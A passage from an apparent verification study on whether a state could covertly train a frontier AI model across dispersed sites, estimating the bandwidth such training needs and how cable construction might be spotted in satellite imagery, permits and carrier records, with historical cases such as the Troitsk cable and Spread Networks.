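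The team also ran a real test with a model of 12 billion parameters, with one of the eight learners in the US Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Douillard (2026) says in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the run used 2 to 5 Gbps between regions. He describes this as achievable over existing connections between data centers, without new custom network infrastructure.

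The announcement also says the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That figure deserves less weight because nobody had set aside extra bandwidth for the conventional method, and the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". It matters more to a verifier that the learners spread across the country trained about as fast as learners in one data center.

### Would this work at frontier scale?

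The evidence on model quality comes from small models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on 26, 72 and 141 billion tokens respectively. They also trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. With Decoupled DiLoCo, it averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the conventional version.

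That longer run took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly one thirtieth of the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The 2-trillion-parameter model is 400 times the size of the one in the run. So the experiments do not yet show that a state could train a model well above that limit this way without losing quality.

The method may improve with scale. The 2-billion-parameter version scored slightly below the conventional one on text after 26 billion tokens and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion. The team argues that the gap closes as models and datasets grow. On image tests, however, the conventional method kept a small lead at both 5 and 9 billion parameters in the comparison across sizes.

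Training probably becomes less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI cites earlier DiLoCo experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. Extending that trend, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing for the same result. By the same trend, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much, so 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites would do the work of about 56,000 in one place. Google's newer method shows little or no loss with eight learners, but a slight loss with 16 on a small model. Harack and colleagues may therefore be somewhat optimistic in assuming, for planning purposes, that dispersed training will lose little efficiency, though a state with chips to spare could accept the loss.

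Compression has a limit too. In Google's tests, cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%. At 2 bits the error rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%. Other methods send only the most important changes. *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced the data each chip sends by a factor of up to 85 while still exchanging at every step. That would bring 3.2 Tbps down to about 38 Gbps, but the method was tested only on models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters.

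The figure of 1.6 Gbps combines the longest interval from the original DiLoCo with the strongest compression that worked in the newer paper. A more cautious estimate uses the newer paper's own settings, sending 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits once every 24 steps. This takes about 33 Gbps with ten-second steps, or about 370 Gbps for 100,000 H100s with 0.9-second steps. Either rate would fit on one wavelength, and an operator could buy an ordinary 100 Gbps lit service to carry the lower one.

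Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the public internet used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models at the end of 2025. One of them, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Its participants worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI estimates that compressing those results more could have allowed a model eight times as large and about 64 times as much computing. That would be about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

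Epoch AI concludes that training a frontier-scale model over the internet is probably feasible, but that the startups and volunteers pursuing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The computing used in their training runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. But a state that has diverted 100,000 H100s already has the chips, and it can connect its sites with better links than a home internet connection.

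Commercial practice is weak evidence for the opposite view. The Transformer article notes that companies still want enormous single sites even though power is hard to get, which suggests that splitting a run has significant drawbacks. But those companies don't need to keep their sites secret, while a state training a model covertly would weigh those drawbacks against the risk of discovery.

A verifier can judge the role of cable without knowing how well low-communication training works. If that method fails at 2 trillion parameters, the state can still train synchronously over one to a few leased fiber pairs. Hidden sites would need huge amounts of new fiber for the largest runs companies imagine, but not for a run of this size between places that already have spare fiber.

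### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, and only some of their time calculating how to change the model. A state could do the calculating at one site and generate the attempts at many others. Those other sites would receive new weights from time to time and send back their attempts as text, with scores. They would not have to exchange anything with each other.

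The sites also don't need the latest weights. Epoch AI explains that attempts generated by a version of the model two to five updates old are usually good enough, so sites can keep generating attempts while new weights are being sent. The startup Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which machines from more than 800 participants helped train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

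At 4 bits per parameter, a copy of the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model is 1 TB. A generating site would need about 13 Gbps of incoming bandwidth to receive a new copy every ten minutes, or 2.2 Gbps to receive one every hour. It would send out much less. At the rate Cankaya estimated for DeepSeek's service, 5,000 chips would produce about 7.5 million tokens per second, or 0.24 Gbps as plain text. A training site that sent weights directly to 19 others every ten minutes would need about 250 Gbps of outgoing bandwidth, though the sites could also pass the weights from one to the next.

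Generating sites can be very small because they need to hold only the compressed weights and some working data. A few servers with eight H100s each would be enough for the model, while a site that trains a full copy needs at least 400 chips.

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a model already trained on text, so the earlier stage is still needed. A state could skip that stage by starting from an openly published model such as Kimi K3. In the Transformer article, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand large-scale reinforcement learning well. But if a violation consisted mostly of reinforcement learning, the state could spread it across more, smaller buildings, using links of the kind many businesses have.

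### Which arrangements need a new cable

The last column leaves out the spur, which any site may need if no fiber reaches it yet. Steps take 10 seconds unless the table gives another figure.

| Training arrangement | Bandwidth per link | New long-distance cable? |
|---|---|---|
| 72 trillion parameters, 23 sites, exchange in a quarter of a second (Epoch AI) | 6 Pbps | Very probably, for about 120 pairs |
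| The same run, exchange spread over the whole 4.8-second step | 240 Tbps | Perhaps not, if five pairs are free |
| 2 trillion parameters, 100,000 H100s, stopping to exchange at every 0.9-second step | 142 to 711 Tbps | Not if 3 to 14 pairs are free |
| 2 trillion parameters, exchange at every step while calculating | 3.2 Tbps | No, four wavelengths |
| 2 trillion parameters, every 24 steps at 4 bits | 33 Gbps | No, lit service is enough |
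| 2 trillion parameters, every 500 steps at 16 bits | 6.4 Gbps | No |
| 2 trillion parameters, every 500 steps at 4 bits | 1.6 Gbps | No |
| 12 billion parameters, four US regions (Douillard) | 2 to 5 Gbps | No, it used existing connections |
| Reinforcement learning, new weights every 10 minutes to every hour | 2.2 to 13 Gbps into each generating site | No |

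## Finding cable construction in satellite and aerial imagery

Most of the training arrangements available to a covert site could use existing long-haul fiber, so any new digging would probably be for the spur. Imagery might show the crew at work or the cable scar, the line of disturbed soil or vegetation that the crew leaves behind.

A spur is most useful as evidence at a small site, where imagery shows fewer other signs of a data center. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists describes the large halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment that sharp images show at data centers of 50 to 100 megawatts or more. If a state put its chips in an old factory instead, a trench across the neighboring field might be one of the few outdoor changes.

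### How crews install cable

Crews have five common ways to install a cable:

- Open trench: an excavator or a chain trencher cuts a slot 30 to 60 cm wide and about a meter deep. The crew lays conduit or cable in the slot and puts the soil back.
- Plow: a tractor pulls a vibrating blade through the ground and feeds the cable in behind it. The slit is under 10 cm wide and closes almost at once, so the tractor's tracks are often easier to see than the slit. Plowing needs open ground without much rock.
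- Directional drilling: a rig bores a curved hole under a road, river or street and pulls a conduit back through it. The crew digs only a pit at each end.
- Existing conduit: the crew opens access covers and pulls the cable through, or blows it through with compressed air.
- Power line: the crew hangs a fiber cable from the towers, or replaces the top wire, which protects the line from lightning, with one that has fibers inside.

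The speeds below are rough planning figures for easy ground. Rock, heavy rain or a dense town can cut them by more than half.

| Method | Distance per crew per day | What an image may show during the work | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trench | 0.3 to 1 km | Excavators, heaps of soil, the open slot | A strip 3 to 6 m wide |
| Plow | 1 to 3 km | A tractor and a reel carrier | A faint strip 2 to 3 m wide |
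| Directional drilling | 0.1 to 0.3 km | A drill rig, tanks of drilling mud, pits | Patches a few meters across, 100 to 300 m apart |
| Existing conduit | 2 to 5 km | A van, a compressor and a reel trailer | Nothing |
| Power line | 2 to 4 km | Winches, reels and lift trucks below the towers | Almost nothing |

Cable arrives on wooden or steel reels about two meters across, each holding roughly 5 km. A long job needs a yard to store them, and a stack of reels is better evidence of cable than a trench is. Access covers are harder to spot because they are about a meter wide, spaced several hundred meters or more apart on a rural route, and often buried under soil. An amplifier hut is about the size of a shipping container and easy to see, but it looks much like other small utility buildings.

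A state that wanted to avoid leaving a trench scar would run the fiber through conduit or along a power line where it could. A power line suits a covert data center particularly well because the building needs a lot of electricity anyway. If the state builds a new line to the site, the line's top wire can contain the fibers without a separate trench. Crews can also lay cable in the same trench as a water main, which gives the digging an innocent explanation.

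### How long a scar lasts

The scar left by burying a cable fades as plants grow back or people work the ground again, so how long it lasts depends mostly on the terrain. In deserts it can last for decades. Tracks from US Army tank exercises in the Mojave Desert in the early 1940s are still visible.

On pasture, a scar usually disappears within one or two growing seasons. On cropland, it lasts only until the farmer next plows, which may be a few weeks later. It sometimes reappears in a dry summer as a stripe of taller or paler crop, because the loosened soil holds water differently. Archaeologists use the same effect to find buried walls and ditches from the air.

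Tree cover can completely hide a narrow trench, but if the crew has to clear a strip five or ten meters wide for its machines, the gap in the trees may remain for decades. Grass beside roads grows back within a season, and other utilities keep digging in the same verge. A patched trench in asphalt can stay visible for years, though it looks like any other street repair.

### What optical images and radar can resolve

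Each pixel in the sharpest commercial satellite images covers a width of 30 to 50 cm on the ground. At 30 cm, a cable reel is six or seven pixels across and an excavator is about 30 pixels long, so an analyst can recognize both. A trench is one or two pixels wide. A plow slit is narrower than a pixel, but it may still be visible if it contrasts with its surroundings, because people are good at noticing a faint line that continues through thousands of pixels.

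Coarser images cover more ground but lose narrow scars. If bare soil is twice as bright as the grass around it, a scar one meter wide fills a tenth of a 10-meter pixel and makes the pixel only 10% brighter. The brightness of grass can change by more than that between seasons.

Studies of other lines show that detection depends on the surroundings. *Automated Linear Disturbance Mapping via Semantic Segmentation of Sentinel-2 Imagery* (2024) describes a neural network that maps pipelines and other long clearings in the forests of Alberta, Canada, from free satellite images with 10-meter pixels. The network rarely confused one type of line with another, even where they ran side by side. But underground pipelines in residential areas did not appear in the images, because there was no gap in the trees to mark their route.

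Buried farm drains are closer in size to a cable than forest pipelines are. Earlier methods of detecting them had mixed success. *Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Accurate Detection of Subsurface Tile Drainage Pipes* (Breitkopf, Hackel and colleagues, 2022) tested two neural networks on drains, and both did better than a basic version of a standard design. But drains show up in images because they dry the soil above them, and dry soil is paler. A cable does not dry the soil, so its trace fades once the trench has settled. The detection rate for drains or forest pipelines would therefore be much too high an estimate for fiber.

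Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. The simplest way to detect change is to compare the strength of the echo between two passes. A more sensitive method, coherent change detection, compares the exact timing of the radar waves from two passes along nearly the same orbit. If the soil has not moved, the two echoes match closely. Digging rearranges the surface by a few centimeters, so the echoes no longer match, and the trench appears as a dark line on a map of how well they agree.

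Crop growth, rain, plowing and wind in the leaves all spoil the match between radar images that coherent change detection relies on. The method works best on dry, bare ground, where scars are also easiest to see in ordinary images. Free European radar images have pixels of 10 meters or more, which is too coarse for most cable trenches. Commercial radar satellites can reach 25 to 50 cm if a customer orders images of a particular spot.

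Analysts usually combine these tools. In *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, Shin, Richard and colleagues (2024) followed four nuclear test sites from July 2023 to March 2024. They ordered images at 30 to 50 cm resolution for areas under five square kilometers each, and checked the wider surroundings with 3-meter images and low-resolution radar. At Russia's Arctic site, they relied on high-resolution radar during the months without sunlight. Even at these well-known sites, the images left several possible explanations for much of the activity they saw.

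### The Troitsk cable

In the mid-1970s, radio analysts at the CIA's Moscow station began picking up stray signals from a microwave link between the Soviet Ministry of Defense and a nuclear weapons laboratory at Troitsk, outside the city. James Olson, a CIA officer who later worked on the operation, tells the story in Spyscape's *The Nuclear Superhighway*. The Soviets eventually noticed the leak and closed it, but by then the CIA had heard people on the link discussing a new and much more secure communication system.

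Satellite images showed a trench along a major highway leading from Moscow toward Troitsk. According to Olson, the CIA watched crews lay conduit and install manholes about every 50 yards (46 meters), and could see the spools of cable. It concluded that the Soviets were burying a secret line between the laboratory and the center of Moscow.

Technicians used the images to build a copy of a manhole and the trench at a CIA training site, where three officers practiced breaking in. But the CIA still could not tell from the images which conduits held cables, how thick the cables were, how much water stood in the manhole, or whether there was a ladder, so someone had to go and look before Olson could climb in.

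Olson gives a slightly different account in The CyberWire's *Dealing with Russia*, where he says the CIA had watched part of the construction from satellites and knew what kind of cables the Soviets were using. Both versions could be true if the reels showed the type of cable but not which conduits the crew put it in. He may also have confused what the satellites had shown with what officers found on the ground, since he was speaking several decades later.

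The core of the story is well supported. Peake (2007), reviewing the book *Spycraft* for the CIA's journal, describes a device that the agency attached to an underground cable near Moscow. The device recorded traffic between the Ministry of Defense and a nuclear research institute at Krasnaya Pakhra, a settlement near Troitsk. Peake does not mention satellites, but the book, co-written by a former head of the CIA's technical service, says a KH-11 satellite revealed the trench. NBC Chicago's *How a U.S. spy tapped into Russian communication lines* reports that Olson repeated the satellite part to CNBC, but this does not add a new witness.

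The case shows that 1970s satellites could reveal a cable trench, but the CIA had two advantages that a verifier often lacks. The agency knew that a new system was coming, and it knew both ends of the link, so it had only a few roads to watch. The construction was also unusually conspicuous because the route had a manhole every 46 meters, or about 22 per kilometer. A modern crew can blow fiber through a kilometer or more of conduit between access points.

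A satellite image can show that someone is burying a cable, but not how many fibers it contains or what they are for. That missing information would matter even more today, when the same trench could hold a few fibers or thousands.

### Cable scars at Kapustin Yar

US photo-interpreters were looking for buried cables well before the Troitsk operation. In April 1964 the National Photographic Interpretation Center finished *Launch Complex C, Kapustin Yar/Vladimirovka Missile Test Center, USSR*, a detailed study of part of a Soviet missile range. Its maps have a symbol for "probable cable scar" alongside those for roads, fences and power lines. Some of its photographs dated from December 1959, before the first successful spy satellite, so they must have come from an aircraft.

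The layout of the lines at one finished launch area supported the interpreters' reading, because a crew that controls a launch from a bunker needs wires to the equipment outside. One probable scar ran from the access road into the side of the concrete launch pad. Three others started at a half-buried control bunker. The first led to the access road, the second to a small building with a branch to a vehicle shelter, and the third to an unidentified object about three meters across.

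A second launch area, still under construction, was harder to interpret. A ditch about 15 feet (4.6 meters) across led from the middle of a launch pad to a vehicle bunker, and the interpreters labeled it "possibly for cable lines". A similar ditch at the neighboring pad was about 20 feet across. Shadow hid the bottom of both, so the interpreters could not measure their depth or their width at the base.

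Analysts could identify one nearby water line because a photograph taken before the crew filled in the ditch showed the pipe lying in it. Where they could not see a pipe, they wrote "probable waterline". They said only that a short, angled ditch beside a mound of earth might belong to either the water or the power supply. These ditches were roughly ten times as wide as an ordinary cable trench, and the photographs were sharp enough to measure them, but that sharpness alone did not settle what they were for.

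Cable scars were also secondary evidence two years later, when the center looked for the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces. According to *Hardened Central Command Facilities Moskva Area, USSR* (1966), the interpreters examined every communications facility around Moscow on all the usable photographs. They identified the important ones mainly by their buried antennas and earth-covered control buildings, which resembled those at known missile bases. The maps of two of the chosen sites show cable scars, but the interpreters did not choose the sites because of them.

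In that study, the interpreters saw a long scar south of a control building at Novopetrovskoye and thought it might be an attempt to bury an incoming power line. Haze, snow and cloud hid parts of the sites on several missions.

By about 1970 the center was using cables to describe how sites worked together. In a memorandum to the National Security Agency, *Communications Facilities at the Kapustin Yar SAM Test Range*, it reported that land cables connected ten tracking stations with a radar facility, an electronics test facility and a communications center. Microwave and other radio links then carried traffic farther down the range. A verifier that had found one data center and was searching for its partners would want similar information. But the interpreters were studying a known test range and already had a list of stations that might be connected.

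### More recent cases, mostly in deserts

Desert terrain helped Indian officials spot possible cable trenches in 2020, during a military standoff with China in the high desert of Ladakh. Satellite images showed unusual lines in the sand south of the lake Pangong Tso, according to Dawn's *India says China laying cables to bolster communications at border flashpoint*. One official said that Indian experts judged the lines to be communication cables in trenches and that foreign intelligence agencies agreed. China denied laying the cables, according to Military Periscope's *Government Denies Installing Fiber-Optic Cables On Disputed Border* (2020). Because the officials were unnamed and had an interest in the dispute, the case is better evidence that such lines are visible in satellite images than that these lines held fiber.

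Independent researchers found similar lines at a missile field near Yumen in China's Gansu province. Arms Control Wonk (2021), a nuclear policy blog, describes more than 100 shelters over silo construction sites, spread across about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometers). Trenches connected each possible launch control center to ten silos. The researchers presumed that the trenches were for communication cables, and the regular pattern of ten silos per center makes that more convincing.

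The same researchers had first dated the start of construction to after February 2021. When they went back through older images, they found they had overlooked work that began in March 2020. They knew what to look for, and a missile field is far larger than a cable spur, so analysts could also miss a new cable trench that appears in an image.

China has since added to another of its silo fields. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, report a sprawling network of new military sites. According to MyInd's *China building launch pads near nuclear missile silos, satellite images reveal*, dirt roads and buried conduits connect eight-sided facilities to the launch pads, and experts think the conduits may hold fiber-optic cable.

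All three places are dry, with bare ground and few other utilities, and were already under close watch. An analyst would probably do worse in wet farmland around a provincial town.

### Worked example: a 40 km spur

Suppose the suspicious building is 40 km from the nearest long-haul route, across pasture and cropland. One crew plows in 34 km of the cable at 2 km a day, digs 5 km of open trench near villages at 0.5 km a day, and drills the remaining 1 km under roads and streams at 0.15 km a day. Those parts take 17, 10 and 7 working days, a total of 34, or about seven weeks. Three crews could finish in a little over two weeks.

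The spur would not need an amplifier hut, so an analyst who waited for a new hut to appear would miss it. Over 40 km the fiber loses about 8 decibels, and the joints between reels add perhaps one more, which leaves about an eighth of the light. The signal also has to reach the next amplifier on the long-haul route. If the existing huts stand 80 km apart, the spur joins the route at most 40 km from the nearest one. The signal then travels at most 80 km to reach an amplifier, which is an ordinary distance between amplifiers.

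Satellites with a resolution of about 3 meters photograph most land roughly once a day. If clouds obscure 60% of those images, about 19 clear ones remain from the seven weeks. These might show the trenched sections as a bright line but would probably miss much of the plowed part.

Sharper images are less regular because satellite operators mostly photograph what customers order. If an ordinary farming district gets one usable sharp image every three months, there is about an even chance that one will show the machines during the seven weeks. The scar lasts longer than the work. On pasture where it stayed visible for six months, two or three sharp images would show it.

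Finding the spur in those images without a suspected location would still be very hard. In a hypothetical country of 500,000 square kilometers, about the size of Spain, utilities might bury 50,000 km of cables and pipes a year. They would bury about 6,600 km in the same seven weeks, and the spur would be 0.6% of that. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, one sharp image of the whole country would cost $7.5 million, and a person or program would have to examine every new line in it.

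The odds of spotting cable construction are much better when the analyst already suspects a particular building. Any buried cable to the building has to cross a circle around it. A circle with a radius of 1 km encloses only 3.1 square kilometers, which costs about $50 to photograph at the lowest price, before any minimum order. The analyst could order an image every day. If 40% of days are clear, the average wait for a usable image would be two or three days, so even a scar on cropland would usually still be visible.

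False alarms would also be rarer. If the country's new cables and pipes were spread evenly and ran in random directions, about 0.4 of them would cross such a circle in a year, so the chance of an unrelated crossing during the seven weeks would be about one in twenty. Real utilities cluster along roads and around towns, so the chance would be lower in empty country and higher in a suburb.

| | Searching the whole country | Watching one suspected building |
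|---|---|---|
| Area to photograph | 500,000 km² | 3.1 km² |
| Cost of one sharp image at $15 per km² | $7.5 million | About $50 |
| Unrelated new lines during the seven weeks | About 6,600 km | About 0.05 crossings |

That calculation covers only lines that have nothing to do with the building. A new building normally also gets its own water, sewer and power connections, and their trenches would cross the circle too. The analyst would have the same problem as the interpreters at Kapustin Yar, but with a narrower trench. Reels or lengths of pipe beside the open trench could show what it is for, which is a good reason to order images during the work. Otherwise the analyst can follow the scar away from the building. A water line should lead to a main or a pumping station, and a power cable to a substation. A line that ends at a small access cover beside a railway is more likely to be fiber.

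The building could have a fiber link even if the images show no construction inside the circle. If an earlier owner had left a conduit under the access road, a crew could pull the cable through the last kilometer in an afternoon. Hanging the fiber on the building's existing power line would take about two weeks for the whole 40 km, and the images would show at most a few trucks and reels below the towers.

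## Finding a link in permits, leases and carrier records

Pulling cable through an existing conduit leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph, but the work still creates records. Someone has to order the cable, get permission to work beside the road, and record which strands are joined so that the line can be repaired if digging damages it. In a country with open records, an analyst can read some of these documents remotely.

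### Who holds which records

Each organization that deals with a cable keeps a record of its own involvement. The table shows the records a typical American link would produce.

| Record | Who holds it | Endpoints | Capacity | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom license | State utility regulator | The region at most | No | The builder and its owners |
| Right-of-way agreement or road permit | Highway department, railway or landowner | A short section of the route | Sometimes the number of conduits | The builder or its contractor |
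| Rail or river crossing permit | Regulator or army engineers | The exact crossing | Conduits, sometimes fibers | The builder |
| Environmental statement | Agency that funds or approves the project | Usually the whole route | Rarely | The project's sponsor |
| Excavation notice | A regional "one-call" center | Where and when a crew will dig | No | The digging company |
| Fiber lease | Carrier and customer | Both ends | Number of strands | Yes, though it may be a shell company |
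| Splice and maintenance records | Carrier and its repair crews | Both ends and every joint | Strands in use | Often only a circuit number |
| Equipment order | Manufacturer and installer | Delivery addresses | Yes, closely | The buyer |

The public records mostly cover digging, while a link's capacity and customer appear mainly in private records, which an outsider would need a court order or an informant to see.

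Some public files are very detailed. In Pennsylvania, a company that wants to run fiber across a railway applies to the state's Public Utility Commission. Gigapower (2025) applied for a crossing through an engineer at its contractor, Corning, and attached a drawing. A sketch the commission approved for another crossing, in Lawrence Township, shows the pole numbers and apparently the size of the cable, 24 fibers. A river crossing can also create a federal record. A notice from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes two conduits that the carrier Zayo planned to bore under a river in Fort Worth, Texas, and names the towns at both ends of the route.

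Builders who want public money have to disclose more. PennREN's *NEPA Environmental Assessment* (2010) covers a planned statewide fiber network for education and research in Pennsylvania. The grant file of KINBER, the organization behind the network, includes the cable's specifications and a letter of intent with an equipment maker, both of which a private builder would normally keep confidential.

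Excavation notices may be the most useful public records because they come before the digging. The plans in the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Railroad Permit Application* (2026) cite a state law that requires 3 to 10 working days' notice of construction. The network engineer Leo Bicknell explains in a mailing-list message (Bicknell (2009), in *Fiber cut*) that companies with buried cables subscribe to a feed of planned dig addresses so they can mark their lines with paint. An analyst with access to such a feed would have time to order a sharp satellite image of the open trench.

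Permit records can miss a link, however. Pennsylvania's road rule requires a permit to place utility lines beside a state road (Justia, 2024), but on many highways a company needn't apply again to pull cable through conduit that already has a permit, as long as it doesn't open the surface. Pulling cable this way, which is the hardest method to spot by satellite, therefore also leaves the fewest public records.

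Permits are also poor evidence of who will use a link, since the applicant may be a contractor or an obscure subsidiary. Similarly, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI can analyze a whole data center thoroughly from permits and images and still not know whose models run there.

### What a dark fiber lease hides from the carrier

A carrier that leases out dark fiber can't tell whether a fiber pair carries 10 Gbps or 51 Tbps. It knows which strands it leased, where they end, where its technicians joined them, and who pays the bill. It also knows the length of the path and how much light the fiber loses, because the customer needs those figures to choose equipment.

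The number of strands sets only a loose upper limit on capacity, since a single pair can be enough for two sites to train a large model together.

The customer's amplifiers often sit in the carrier's huts and use its electricity, but their power consumption is a poor guide to how many wavelengths are in use because each amplifier serves a whole fiber. Measuring the brightness of the light could also mislead the carrier if the operator fills empty wavelengths with noise, as some do to keep the total light steady.

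Equipment makers may know much more about capacity than the carrier does. Spread Networks (2010), which sold dark fiber between Chicago and New Jersey to trading firms, gave each customer its own fiber pair to operate. *Spread Networks to debut low latency New York to Chicago dark fiber* (Hardy, 2010) reports that four equipment makers offered to install, maintain and monitor the customers' equipment. One of them, ADVA, monitored the routes and reported delays in real time, according to the trade blog IP Carrier. The operator of a covert site would probably do this work itself, but it would still have to obtain the transmitters.

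The splice record is the best carrier document for tracing a site's partners. It lists every joint along a strand, so a reader can follow the strand from the panel in one building to the panel in another. An inspector with access to one end can check the record with a reflectometer, which sends pulses of light into the fiber and times the echoes to measure the distance to each joint within a few meters. If the record shows a strand ending 12 km away and the reflectometer shows it continuing for 60 km, the record is probably false. The check normally works only as far as the first amplifier.

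### InterTubes: a map from public records

The most thorough test of what public records can reveal about fiber comes from the United States. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, mapped the long-haul cables of 20 companies in four steps:

1. They started with nine companies that had published the exact locations of their cables. This gave them 267 cities and 512 conduits.
2. They checked those routes against agency filings, environmental statements, right-of-way documents, press releases and fiber leases. The same documents showed which companies shared a conduit.
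3. They added 11 companies whose published maps showed which cities a link joined but not the path between them. They provisionally drew each link along the nearest known right-of-way, such as a road or railway.
4. They searched the public records again to confirm or correct these provisional paths.

The finished map has 273 cities and 542 conduits. Sprint's link between Los Angeles and San Francisco was one that needed the later steps, because the company's map gave no detailed path for it. The team searched the web for the two cities, two carriers' names and the words "fiber iru", and found an agency filing that showed Sprint sharing a conduit with AT&T and three other carriers. In Florida, a lease showed that Cox used another company's fiber between Ocala and Gainesville. Lawsuits also helped, because landowners along railways had sued carriers over cables there and the settlements were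 public.

The team treated a route as validated if it followed a known right-of-way or if several companies' links ran along the same path. One route outside Laurel, Mississippi, followed no road or railway, but the team could see a right-of-way there in satellite images. These checks make the routes believable, but they can't show how many others are missing. The US had no official map to compare with, though its communications regulator had recommended collecting better data and Germany was already doing so. Commercial maps looked much the same, but this is weak confirmation because the team suspected that the sellers had used the same evidence.

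The team called its map incomplete, and some of the gaps are large. It covers 20 companies, while the internet has more than 40,000 separately run networks. The map shows 18 companies in one conduit between Portland and Seattle, but the names of routers along internet paths pointed to 13 more. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) used a version of the data with 540 links and found 31 whose paths were unknown. These made up about 6% of the links but a third of the total distance, because most were long east-west routes.

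The bigger concern for a verifier is that every link in the study came from a map that a company had published. Public records helped the team locate the cables and identify who shared them, but the study did not test whether records can reveal a cable whose owner has not disclosed it.

The map also omits the kind of cable a covert site would most likely need. The team counted a link as long-haul if it was at least 30 miles (48 km) long, joined towns of at least 100,000 people, or served at least two providers. A private 40 km spur to a building outside a small town meets none of these conditions. The rest of the site's link could run through existing shared conduits, where one more customer would not change the map. About 90% of the conduits held fiber from at least two of the 20 companies, and more than half held fiber from at least four.

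Later projects have connected physical maps with measurements of internet traffic. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) cites several of them, including iGDB, a 2022 database of physical and logical links, and Nautilus, which matches internet routes to submarine cables. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) used iGDB to estimate data paths between the data centers of large cloud companies. Even for these well-known data centers, the researchers had to rely on a plausible assumption that the companies' private fiber often shares conduits with other carriers' cables.

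Fiber inside cities is harder to map because operators generally don't share their layouts, according to *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Monitoring* (2026). The researchers instead looked up addresses in the Tel Aviv area on telecom companies' customer websites. They found fiber on at least one side of most streets and concluded that it is reasonable to assume fiber runs along every city street. A covert site in a city might therefore need a new cable only from the street to the building.

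### How secret was the Spread Networks line?

Spread Networks built about 825 miles (1,330 km) of new fiber from Chicago to Carteret, New Jersey, on the straightest path it could find, because a shorter path let traders' orders arrive sooner. It did not announce the line until June 2010, after several years of work. "It's not easy to keep a fiber build quiet," Hardy wrote on the day of the announcement. If a private company could hide more than 1,000 km of trench in the United States, a state should easily be able to hide 40 km.

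In *Flash Boys*, a book about high-speed trading, Michael Lewis describes how the company kept its line secret. In the summer of 2009 it had 205 crews of eight men digging in separate groups. The crews knew only the nearby part of the route, and nobody told them what the line was for. If a passerby asked, they were to say "Just laying fiber." They were also told to report anyone who dug near the line or asked a lot of questions to the head office.

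However, regulators had already made some details public. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *In the Matter of the Petition of Northeastern ITS, LLC* (2009), an order from April 2009, 14 months before the announcement, licensed Northeastern ITS and identified it as a wholly owned subsidiary of Spread Networks. It listed the parent's three owners and their shares, with 75% belonging to Barksdale Communications. It also described a planned east-to-west route of dark fiber that private customers might use to connect "highly valued data-centric facilities" in New Jersey. Only the financial information was under seal.

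Local officials in Pennsylvania knew about the line too. A contractor told the supervisors of Lawrence Township that crews would start laying a Northeastern ITS cable in January 2010, according to the local news site GantNews. The state's transportation department had already approved the plans. The contractor promised to hang notices on residents' doors and gave a phone number for questions. It expected the project to create 420 jobs in Pennsylvania and bring in $1.25 million in taxes and permit fees.

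Other permits must have existed all along the route. WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link* mentions permits to blast rock and dig the new trench. Hoch's *Spread Networks*, the architects' page about the project, says the firm handled the permits for several amplifier buildings of 1,960 square feet (182 square meters) each. IP Carrier puts these buildings 120 km apart, which would mean about ten along the whole line.

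So the company hid the cable's purpose and full route, but it hid the cable's existence from almost nobody who lived or worked nearby. The contractor in Lawrence Township described the line as a backbone for communities in northern Pennsylvania, which was incomplete but not false. Two years after the announcement, Northeastern ITS (2012) sold a 10 Gbps connection to a partnership in the small city of Franklin, Pennsylvania.

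Some of the cover may have been accidental. In *Riding the Wall Street Trail*, the book's epilogue, Lewis talks to cyclists who had watched the crews digging near Boalsburg in 2010. A local official had told them that the government was building the line to bring fast internet to colleges. PennREN was planning such a network that year, and its office was at Pennsylvania State University, a few kilometers from Boalsburg, so the official may have confused the two projects.

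A competitor could have worked out the route by searching for Northeastern ITS in the files of each state and township along it, but would have needed to know that name first. The relevant filings are easy to pick out now only because Spread Networks later announced what it had built. At the time, they were among thousands of filings about ordinary cables.

A state can hide a cable more easily than Spread Networks could. The company was hiding from its competitors, but it had to tell the authorities where it was digging. A government hiding a cable from foreigners can decide which of its own offices learn about it, or exempt the project from permits.

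### The unmapped cable at Tysons Corner

In 2000 a crew working on an office building at Tysons Corner, Virginia, near CIA headquarters, cut a fiber cable that nobody on the site knew about. Within moments three black SUVs arrived, about half a dozen men in suits got out, and one said, "You just hit our line" (Gardner 2009, *Metro Dig at Tysons Stirs Underground Intrigue*, *Washington Post*).

The men didn't say whose line it was. Aaron Georgelas, the developer, assumed it belonged to the federal government and carried secret intelligence traffic, partly because an AT&T crew fixed the cable the same day instead of taking several days. AT&T then tried to charge his company $300,000 but gave up as soon as he objected.

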